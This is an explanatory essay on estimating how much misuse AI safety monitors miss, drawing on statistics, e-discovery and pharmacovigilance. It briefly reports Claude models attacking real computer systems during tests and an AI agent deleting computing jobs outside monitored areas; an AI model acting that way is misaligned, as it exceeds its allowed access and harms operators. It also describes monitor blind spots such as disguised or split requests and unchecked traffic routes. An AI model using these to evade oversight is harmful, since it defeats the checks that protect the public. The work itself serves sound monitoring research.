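OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates for rare kinds of conversation. These rates concern users' wellbeing rather than harmful use, but they are subject to the same errors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the following estimates.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
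| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns are not always comparable. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A labeller that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless messages would produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if no such messages existed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. It describes the rates as initial estimates that may change materially. But it gives no error rates or confidence intervals, so readers cannot correct the figures or tell whether they are too high or too low. Experts might well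 disagree about which users are in crisis. On the different task of grading ChatGPT's answers in such conversations, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ways Claude might undermine users' grasp of reality or control over their own decisions. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. They estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 involving severe vulnerability each day.

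With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval does not include label error, which could be much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale. The filter also removed just over 10% of conversations with moderate or severe problems, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

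More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This suggests that large mistakes are rare, but rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. If Opus rated 1 in 2,000 non-severe conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Such mistakes are plausible because moderate cases are common in some areas. For example, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

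The study cannot be used to estimate harmful use, because its first stage also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. In a similar study of those conversations, the labeller's recall would be harder to measure, because the rate would be much lower and users would hide what they want.

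## Estimating what the monitor missed

To calculate recall, a company needs to know how many harmful conversations its monitor missed, but it has no list of them. Other rates are easier to measure. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading flagged conversations, and the share of traffic flagged is close to the false-positive rate. Innocent users also reveal false positives by complaining when they are blocked, but people who get help with a fraud don't report misses.

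A company can't tell from the cases it has found how much misuse its monitor missed. Anthropic describes the operations in its September 2026 threat report as the most notable and novel it has identified. Only one involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and in that one the operators were copying Claude's abilities. The published cases don't show whether stronger safeguards kept attackers away from these models, few attackers had tried them yet, or the monitor missed more of the misuse involving them.

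Laboratory tests measure recall on known attacks, which may not resemble what attackers send today. Five methods can give partial estimates of recall on real traffic, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Reading what the detectors did not flag

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection. Software selects the documents that are probably relevant. Lawyers then read a random sample of the rest to estimate elusion, the share of unselected documents that are relevant. They call this an *elusion test*.

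Suppose the software finds 10,000 relevant documents in a collection of 100,000, and lawyers find nothing relevant in a random 3,000 of the other 90,000. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of those 90,000 are relevant, so the software missed at most 90 documents. Its recall is then at least 10,000 / 10,090, or about 99%.

The same test is almost useless when harm is very rare. Suppose the monitor on the illustrative service confirms 90 dangerous conversations in a day, and reviewers find none in a random 3,000 of the other 100 million. The upper limit is again 0.1%, but that now allows 100,000 missed conversations:

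lowest plausible recall = 90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09%

Recall could therefore be anything from below 0.1% to 100%. To show that it is at least 50%, reviewers would need to read about 3.3 million unflagged conversations and find none dangerous, which would take nine years at 1,000 a day. Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is tiny. If one in a million unflagged conversations is dangerous, the monitor has missed 100 dangerous conversations and caught 90, so its recall is 47%.

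Elusion tests are much more practical near the end of a cascade. In the cascade described earlier, the last automatic stage rejects about 19,800 conversations a day, of which about four are dangerous. Reviewers have time for about 700 more reviews a day. If they sample from these rejected conversations, they will find a missed case about once a week, compared with about once every 20 years if they sample from all unflagged traffic.

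The later stages of a monitor can discard many real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the two-stage system that Anthropic uses to look for misbehaviour by Claude inside the company. The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discards many true positives, and in two cases most of them. Checking a sample of what the second stage rejected would reveal such losses, but not the cases that the first stage missed.

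### Sampling just under the threshold

Banks test their money-laundering alerts with a more targeted sample, a method they call *below-the-line testing*. Suppose a bank's software raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a week. Investigators sample customers who deposited between $8,000 and $10,000 and examine them as if the software had raised an alert. If several look suspicious, the threshold is too high.

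An AI company can do the same with risk scores. Suppose its detector flags the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, and 90 are dangerous. Reviewers read 2,000 of the next 10,000 and find one dangerous conversation, which suggests that those 10,000 contain about five. If there were no others, recall would be 90 / 95, or 95%. The reviewers then read 2,000 of the next 90,000 and find none, but those 90,000 could still contain up to 135, and nobody has read any of the remaining 99.9 million.

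The 95% figure is based on the assumption that dangerous conversations become rarer as scores fall and are almost absent at the bottom. That assumption is more plausible for banks than for AI companies. Money launderers want to move as much cash as possible, so those avoiding the threshold will often stay just under it. Someone misusing an AI system gains nothing from a high risk score, and a well-disguised request may score no higher than a request for a recipe.

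Below-the-line testing is better suited to deciding whether to move the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold enough to double the flags would catch about five more dangerous conversations a day. At $10 a review, each one would cost about $20,000 to find, which is a lot for a minor scam but very little for a weapon.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works with two detectors.

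Suppose that, after human review, detector A has found 60 dangerous conversations and detector B has found 50, with 40 in common. B caught two-thirds of A's cases. If it also caught two-thirds of all the dangerous conversations, then its 50 are two-thirds of the total:

total ≈ 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the detectors found 70 different conversations, so both missed about five. A's recall is 80%, B's is 67%, and their combined recall is 93%.

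The 95% interval for the total runs from 70 to about 81, but it accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that B is as likely to flag conversations that A misses as those A catches. If another 75 conversations are so well disguised that neither detector can flag them, the counts stay the same, but the real total is 150 and combined recall is 47%.

Smaller shared weaknesses also make the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and each detector independently catches 90% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Each will find 55 on average, with 42.5 in common, so the formula gives a total of 71 instead of 100. Combined recall appears to be 95% when it is 68%. The estimated total will be too high if the detectors specialise in different cases. For example, if one mainly catches harmful code and the other harmful prose, they will have few cases in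 common.

Detectors A and B must check the same traffic separately. In a cascade, B receives only what A has flagged, so every case B finds is already on A's list. If A found 60 cases and B confirmed 50 of them, the formula would give a total of 60 × 50 / 50 = 60, no matter how many cases A had missed.

Anthropic's self-assessment suits this method because it can check every conversation without another detector flagging it first. But Zhang and colleagues do not publish how many cases self-assessment and Anthropic's other detection methods each found, or how many they found in common, so outsiders cannot estimate the total number of cases.

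Recall can depend heavily on whether a company counts accounts or requests, because a single account can send most of the harmful requests. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment caught more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to NCMEC. If a company caught 900 harmful accounts that each sent ten harmful requests but missed one that sent 100,000, its recall would be 99.9% by account and 8% by request.

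### Inserting known test cases

A company can also write harmful test cases, send them through its own service and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 180 of 200, its recall on these cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. This method works however rare real misuse is, but the result applies only to cases like the test cases.

The next table divides the 200 invented cases by type.

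| Type of test case | Inserted | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded request | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Task split across conversations | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Request disguised as fiction or coursework | 40 | 28 | 70% |

If half of real attackers disguise their requests, 30% split them up and 20% write plainly, overall recall is 82%, not 90%. The company doesn't know the real mix and can't learn it from the attackers it catches, because those who write plainly are the easiest to catch. It should therefore report recall for each type separately, though no weighting of those figures can account for disguises that nobody tested.

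Test cases placed directly in the review queue test only the reviewers, who tend to overlook rare targets, while cases sent from ordinary-looking accounts also test the logging, detectors and thresholds. If the detectors flag 190 of the 200 cases and reviewers confirm 180, the company knows that each step missed ten. Testing a monitor that follows accounts for weeks requires accounts with weeks of believable activity, because a new account that asks only about nerve agents is too easy to catch. Examples that engineers used to train the detector are also too easy to catch.

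A person trying to evade the monitor will find weaknesses that a fixed list of cases does not cover. Thezvi reports that a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by trying to evade it. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic was already aware of worse ones.

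### Rescanning old traffic

A company that has kept old conversations can check them again with a better model. Suppose its monitor confirmed 90 dangerous conversations last month, and a newer model now finds 110, including 81 of the original 90. The other 29 are proven misses, so the old monitor's recall was at most 90 / 119, or 76%. A random sample in which no misses are found can only give a lower bound on recall. The newer model also missed nine of the original 90. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the two sets to estimate a total of about 122 dangerous conversations, which will be too low if the monitor and the newer model tend to miss the same ones.

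Anthropic ran a very large rescan after Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The rescan looked for misconduct by models rather than users, but it illustrates the method well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for these transcripts, and they missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

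Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again was a useful but small check. A scan with only 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident.

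Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked in a letter which dates, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The question about coverage mattered because the fourth incident was in transcripts that the first scan had left out, so a more accurate detector in that scan would not have found it.

### The 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a much larger gap in coverage on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon.

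Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any of the about 133 million exchanges from the feedback platforms. The internal-use setting described earlier caused this by switching off both blocking and logging. In an earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low".

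After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read all 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, plus a random 30 of the 378 from red-teaming. The worst they found was a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

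This is fairly strong evidence that nobody misused the platforms openly. Suppose Sonnet 5 recognised only half of real cases, and staff never misjudged one. If there had been five real cases, it would have missed them all only about 3% of the time. Even a mediocre scan of everything can therefore rule out far more than a random sample can. But this calculation assumes the misses are independent. One careful person who disguised every request the same way could have escaped detection every time, and Sonnet 5's recall on such requests is unknown. The scan also looked only for biology, so it can't rule out help with cyberattacks or fraud.

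The evidence is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have gained access through a red-teaming job, where their dangerous requests would have looked like part of the work. Finding no bad transcripts in a sample of 30 is compatible with up to about 34 bad ones among the 378.

### Why coverage comes first

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

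A monitor can catch only what reaches it:

overall recall = share of harmful use that reaches the detectors × recall on that share

Suppose the detectors have 90% recall and check 99.9% of traffic. If half the attackers have found the unchecked 0.1%, overall recall is 45%. The share of traffic the detectors check is therefore a poor guide to the share of harmful use they check.

Sampling the monitor's logs would have missed the contractor gap, and so would sampling exchanges that scored just under a threshold, because the exchanges in the gap had no scores. Capture–recapture has a similar limit: if one setting switches off both detectors, it does not count the conversations they both missed. Rescanning worked because Anthropic still had the transcripts and, by then, knew which ones to scan.

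Inserted test cases could have exposed the fault much sooner if someone had sent them through the contractors' platform with the contractors' settings. One known harmful request a week would have revealed it within days. A company should therefore send test cases through every route to its models before it calculates recall.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the incident, recommends keeping logging separate from the switch that turns blocking on and off. This would have limited the damage because reviewers could still have seen the flags. The post also suggests that an independent service record each request's identifier and settings before letting it through, so that software could compare these records with the monitor's own and report anything missing. These engineering suggestions directly address what went wrong, but they are untested.

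Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's internal monitors checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other API traffic that shows signs of tool use. A harmful action in that other traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked if no other monitor flags it. If there were 100 such actions, there would be an 82% chance that the monitor checked none of them. Improving the model that does the checking would not change that figure.

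### Cases that outsiders noticed first

In April 2026 Anthropic learned of another problem with its contractors, only through a tip from outside the company. The Next Web reports that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

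OpenAI likewise found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public. Problems inside Anthropic also often came to light by accident. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says that in the failures Anthropic disclosed, the systems set up to detect problems were almost never the first to detect them. In one, an AI agent working outside the monitored area deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic noticed the agent because the jobs had disappeared.

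A company can estimate recall from outside reports by checking, for each report it confirms, whether its monitor had already flagged the same activity. If the monitor had flagged four out of ten, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%. This is a form of capture–recapture with outsiders as the second detector. Victims, journalists and the police find cases in very different ways from a language model, so they are less likely to miss the same cases as the monitor. But they mostly notice misuse that has already caused visible harm and that they can connect to an AI system, so their reports would probably not include someone quietly researching a weapon.

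The number of incidents a company reports to the authorities is a poor substitute for an estimate of what its monitor missed. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about them, so a company whose monitor misses more will have fewer to report.

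## Finding kinds of misuse nobody was looking for

The methods in the earlier sections look for harms the company has already named. A new kind of misuse has no detector and no test cases, so it can spread without appearing in any of the company's figures. Drug regulators have spent decades learning which odd patterns in reports from doctors, patients and drug companies may point to a side effect nobody predicted.

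### From a report to a decision

A *spontaneous report* describes someone who fell ill after taking a drug, and is sent by a person who suspects a connection. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts nearly 17.9 million cases in the European Union's database. The World Health Organization's VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Software therefore counts how often each drug appears with each illness and flags the pairs that appear together unusually often.

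The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a *signal* as information that suggests a new link between a drug and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is likely enough to be true to justify checking. For example, a known reaction may be more severe than doctors thought. The table summarises the path from signal to action, with a possible equivalent for an AI company.

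| Step | Drug regulator | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds drug and illness pairs that stand out | Finds pairs of harm and product feature that stand out |
| Validation | Reads the reports, removes duplicates and checks whether the link is already known | Reads the flagged conversations, merges repeats and checks whether the pattern is known |
| Confirmation | A second regulator decides within 30 days whether the signal needs a wider investigation | Someone outside the detection team decides whether to investigate |
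| Assessment | Weighs all the evidence, including trials and laboratory work | Tests whether the feature makes the harm easier and searches older traffic |
| Action | Changes the leaflet, restricts the drug or keeps watching | Builds a detector, changes the feature or keeps watching |

When drug regulators validate a suspected side effect, they look for cases where the illness began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and returned when the patient started again. An AI company can run a similar test deliberately by switching a feature off for a random group of accounts and checking whether the suspicious requests stop or move to another feature.

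Few potential signals pass these checks. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 in 2025, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. The agency had validated 33 of those and national regulators the other 27, so only about 1 in 36 of the agency's potential signals reached the committee. According to a bulletin from Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS), 71 signals were confirmed in Europe in 2024, and 32 of them led to changes in a drug's official product information.

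### Comparing shares of flags

The reports do not show how many people took a drug and stayed well, so regulators can't use them to calculate how often it causes an illness. Instead, they use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of illnesses reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

Suppose an AI company launches an agent feature that can operate a web browser. In the first month, the company's detectors raise 2,000 flags on the feature, 20 of them for credential theft (stealing passwords and other login details). Everything else the company offers produces 98,000 flags, 100 of them for credential theft.

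| | Credential theft | Other harms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent feature | a = 20 | b = 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | c = 100 | d = 97,900 | 98,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 1% / 0.102% ≈ 9.8

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) ≈ 9.9

The two are nearly equal whenever the harm makes up a small share of both rows. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual screening criteria. One common rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of 2 or more, and a chi-square statistic of 4 or more. Chi-square measures how far the table is from what chance would produce, and here it is about 124. Another rule requires at least three reports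 and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval for the PRR here runs from 6.1 to 15.8, so the agent feature meets both rules.

A ratio of 9.8 means that a flag on the agent feature is 9.8 times as likely to concern credential theft as a flag elsewhere, not that the feature's users are 9.8 times as likely to steal passwords. Cutroneo and colleagues say that many published drug studies make this mistake, and they recommend calling the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" until someone has read the cases.

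Screening many pairs also produces coincidences. A company with 50 features and 100 types of harm has 5,000 pairs to test. Even if no feature really differed from the others, up to 2.5% of the pairs, or 125, could have an interval entirely above 1. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes tests that allow for this. They shuffle the counts many times as if no drug had any unusual effect, and record the most extreme result each time. A result from the actual data counts only if it exceeds nearly all of those extremes. Repeating the screen every week produces further coincidences, which need separate methods.

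### Shrinking ratios based on very few cases

Ratios are least reliable when the expected count is tiny. The expected count is the number of flags a pair would have if harms and features were unrelated:

expected = (flags on the feature × flags for the harm) / all flags

For credential theft on the agent feature, the expected number is 2,000 × 120 / 100,000 = 2.4, so the 20 observed flags are 8.3 times that. But suppose a little-used translation feature produces one flag about poisoning a water supply, where the expected number is 0.01. The ratio is 100, so ranking by ratio would put this single flag far above the 20 for credential theft.

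*Shrinkage* pulls such ratios back towards 1 when there is little evidence behind them. One simple version is the *information component* (IC):

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the count is as expected, and each extra point means the ratio of observed to expected doubles. Adding 0.5 to both counts hardly changes the ratio when they are large but changes it a lot when they are small. For the single flag, the ratio becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9 instead of 100, and the IC is 1.6. Tan and colleagues get the same 2.9 by starting from the assumption that a pair's true ratio is probably near 1 and updating it with the one report.

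Screening usually relies on the lower end of the IC's 95% interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, uses this approximation:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 / (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

A pair stands out if the lower limit is above 0. The limit is 2.1 for credential theft and −2.2 for the single flag, so only credential theft stands out. With an expected count of 0.01, a pair would need three flags to stand out, as two would fall just short.

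The IC adds the same ½ to the observed and expected counts of every pair. The *Gamma-Poisson shrinker*, which DuMouchel published in 1999, instead uses the whole table to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. It models each count with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events. The average of that distribution is λ × expected, where λ (lambda) is the pair's true ratio. Most pairs have a λ near 1 and a few have a much higher one, so the model describes the spread of λ with two overlapping gamma distributions, one for each group. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two settings, a shape and a rate. Its average is the shape divided by the rate.

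Software finds the five numbers that best fit the whole table, namely a shape and a rate for each group and the share of pairs in the first group. It then works out, for each pair, the chance that it belongs to the high group. Within either group, the updated average of λ is

(shape + observed) / (rate + expected)

The shrunken ratio is the average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of belonging to each group.

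The next table uses invented settings. In it, 95% of pairs belong to an ordinary group with shape 4 and rate 4, which gives an average ratio of 1. The other 5% belong to a high group with shape 1 and rate 0.2, which gives an average ratio of 5.

| Pair | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 | Lower limit of that ratio | Gamma-Poisson average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, agent feature | 20 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
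| One water-poisoning flag | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Three such flags | 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 18 |

The Gamma-Poisson shrinker barely changes the well-supported ratio and cuts the single flag's ratio as sharply as the IC does. It responds faster than the IC to the third flag, because three flags would be very unlikely if the pair belonged to the ordinary group. When regulators use it, they often require the estimate's fifth percentile, a cautious lower bound, to be at least 2.

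Shrinkage suits spam and petty fraud, where waiting for more cases does little harm, but waiting for a third water-poisoning flag would be a mistake. Drug-safety specialists keep lists of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious illnesses often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. An AI company could keep a similar list of harms for which someone reads every flag, whatever its ratio.

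### How many real side effects these methods find

In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tested the IC on 69 drugs that the US regulator, the FDA, approved in 2015 and 2016. They checked whether the reports had shown signs of side effects before the FDA added them to the drugs' labels. The standard IC found 50% of these side effects.

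They also tried a version that borrows evidence from similar illnesses, so that reports of a swollen eyelid count partly towards swelling around the eye. It found 57%, on average five months sooner than the standard method. The false-positive rates, calculated from the study's figures for Youden's index (recall minus the false-positive rate), are about 25% for the standard method and 32% for the borrowing version. The extra recall came with a similar rise in false alarms, so lowering the standard method's threshold might have achieved much the same. Some of the "false" alarms may be real side effects that the FDA has not yet added to a label.

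PROTECT, a European research project, compared the common statistics and found that the choice among them matters little. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports the project's advice to pick whichever statistic is easiest to use and focus on choosing the threshold, which determines how early signals appear and how much work they create.

The review workload can be heavy. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, looked back at 1,592 pairs of new drugs and serious illnesses that the IC had flagged in VigiBase between 2009 and 2013. Staff made a first assessment of each pair, sent 215 to experts, and ended up with 19 new signals, or one for about every 84 pairs reviewed. Some of the remaining pairs were real side effects that were already on the label.

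A newer method, vigiRank, also considers how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account of the case. It produced six signals from 194 assessments, or 3.1%. Six is a small number, and the centre had changed its staff and procedures in the meantime, though Caster and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference. An AI company could similarly rank patterns higher when the flags come from several unrelated accounts and the conversations contain enough detail to judge.

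*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* points out that doctors report known side effects differently from new ones, so a method that rediscovers known side effects may do worse at finding new ones. If a company tested its screening on well-known past cases of AI misuse, the results could also overstate how well it would detect new kinds.

### Which reporting biases affect AI flags

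**Under-reporting.** Doctors and patients leave many side effects unreported. AI detectors scan all traffic, so they don't rely on anyone filing a report, but they still miss cases, which has a similar effect. If a detector misses the same share of cases everywhere, the PRR hardly changes. But if it catches credential theft half as often in an agent's logs as in ordinary chats, the company in the example would see about 10 flags on the agent feature instead of 20, and a PRR of 4.9 instead of 9.8. Detectors probably miss the most cases on new features, because engineers trained them on older ones.

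**Publicity.** Doctors report a side effect more often after reading about it. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn by its maker because it damaged muscles, reports of the same damage rose for related drugs, according to Cutroneo and colleagues. They add that recent studies have found this bias less important than people once thought. News can also affect AI flags. After a report about a chatbot helping with a crime, curious people will paste the same request into other chatbots. The company may also retrain its detectors on the publicised case, which raises the number of flags even if users haven't changed. Running the new detector on old traffic would show how much of the rise came from the retraining.

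**Duplicates.** A doctor, a patient and a drug company may all report the same case. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, rising to 11% for reports taken from published articles. Duplication is probably a bigger problem for AI flags, because three detectors can flag the same conversation and a program can resend a failed request hundreds of times. If 18 of the 20 credential-theft flags came from one program, the company has found at most three users. It should count accounts, or groups of linked accounts, before calculating any ratio.

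A very common event can hide others, a problem called masking, because the ratios depend on everything else in the table. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured this in the FDA's reports of bone death outside the jaw, where a few groups of drugs accounted for most of the cases. For 34 other drugs with no known link to the illness, the reporting odds ratio should have been about 1, but its median was 0.16. Removing the reports that named one set of dominant drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing a second set raised it to 0.44. This may be an extreme case, since *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites research finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

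A single operation can produce so many AI flags that it hides other misuse from the screen. Suppose a spammer triggers another 18,000 flags on the agent feature. The 20 credential thefts fall from 1% of the feature's flags to 0.1%, and the PRR drops from 9.8 to about 1, although just as many people are stealing passwords. If the company finds a large operation, it should remove that operation's flags and run the screen again.

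**Who uses the product.** Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs can appear to cause it. Similarly, an agent feature for programmers will attract both security testers and criminals, whatever the feature makes possible. Comparing it only with other programming tools removes some of this effect but can hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a cancer drug's damage to the heart may not show up when the drug is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. They recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

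### Total traffic and missing categories

Unlike drug regulators, AI companies know how many people used each feature without raising a flag, so they can calculate a rate directly. Suppose the 100,000 flags in the example came from 100 million sessions, 20 million of them on the agent feature. Credential-theft flags then occur at a rate of 1 per million agent sessions and 1.25 per million other sessions, so the agent feature is no worse than the others. Its PRR is high only because it gets very few flags of other kinds, perhaps since nobody uses it for violent stories.

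If the agent feature had only 1 million sessions, its rate would be 20 per million, about 20 times the rate elsewhere. The same table of flags could come from either situation. A company should therefore use rates per session or per account as its main measure. Ratios of flags are still useful to outsiders who don't know the traffic, and they serve as a check when a detector becomes more sensitive to everything on one feature.

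The second difference, a serious disadvantage, is that a detector can flag only the kinds of harm it was built to recognise, whereas a patient whose fingernails turn purple can report it even if no one has ever heard of a drug doing that. Disproportionality analysis of flags can therefore reveal that a known harm has moved to a new feature, country or technique, but not a kind of harm the detector doesn't cover.

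An "other" category partly fixes this. Anthropic's self-assessment includes a sentence explaining each concern, and for hierarchical summaries, Anthropic asks the model to mention harms that the instructions leave out. These free descriptions are closer to a patient's own words than to scores for a fixed list of harms, but someone still has to find patterns among many thousands of them.

### Grouping conversations without preset categories

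Anthropic built Clio, which it described in a 2024 paper, to find such patterns in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted. It also records details such as the language and how concerning the conversation seems.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then divides them into groups, or clusters.
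3. A model reads a selection of summaries from each cluster, together with some similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description that set the cluster apart.
4. The model arranges the clusters into broader and broader groups, so that an analyst can start with "programming" and work down to something specific.

Clio finds topics without anyone having to list them in advance. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This shows that it can describe common uses well, but gives little evidence of how it handles a topic that appears once.

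Clio also limits what analysts can learn about individuals. The model must leave names and other identifying details out of its summaries and descriptions. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it, which the company must do to stop an operation it has discovered.

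Clio has found misuse that looked harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many automated accounts used similar prompts to write spam meant to push websites up in search results. Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing detectors, which missed some harmful requests involving translation and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs. Finding these errors is probably as valuable as finding new misuse, because a cluster that a model rates as worrying but the detectors miss shows where to collect new training examples.

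Later systems, including the tool that Anthropic opened to outside researchers in 2026, have kept the basic approach. In 2025 researchers at Google proposed a stricter design called Urania, which uses *differential privacy*. This is a mathematical guarantee that removing any one person's data would barely change the published results, so the results can't reveal an isolated case.

Even without the privacy rules, clustering would miss most rare cases. Clio's 2024 paper drew on a million conversations, and a million from the illustrative service would contain one dangerous conversation on average. The algorithm would put it in the nearest large group, perhaps with several hundred chemistry students, under the description "chemistry homework". The summary might also repeat the user's cover story. Clustering works best on misuse that someone repeats thousands of times, such as the dating-app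 operation that sent more than two million messages.

Most conversations that fit no cluster are innocent, so reviewers who search them for misuse would find it slowly. Suppose a dangerous conversation is 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to be among the strangest 0.1%. On the illustrative service, that group would contain 100,000 conversations a day, and five of them would be dangerous. Reviewers who read 1,000 of them a day would find one dangerous conversation every 20 days on average.

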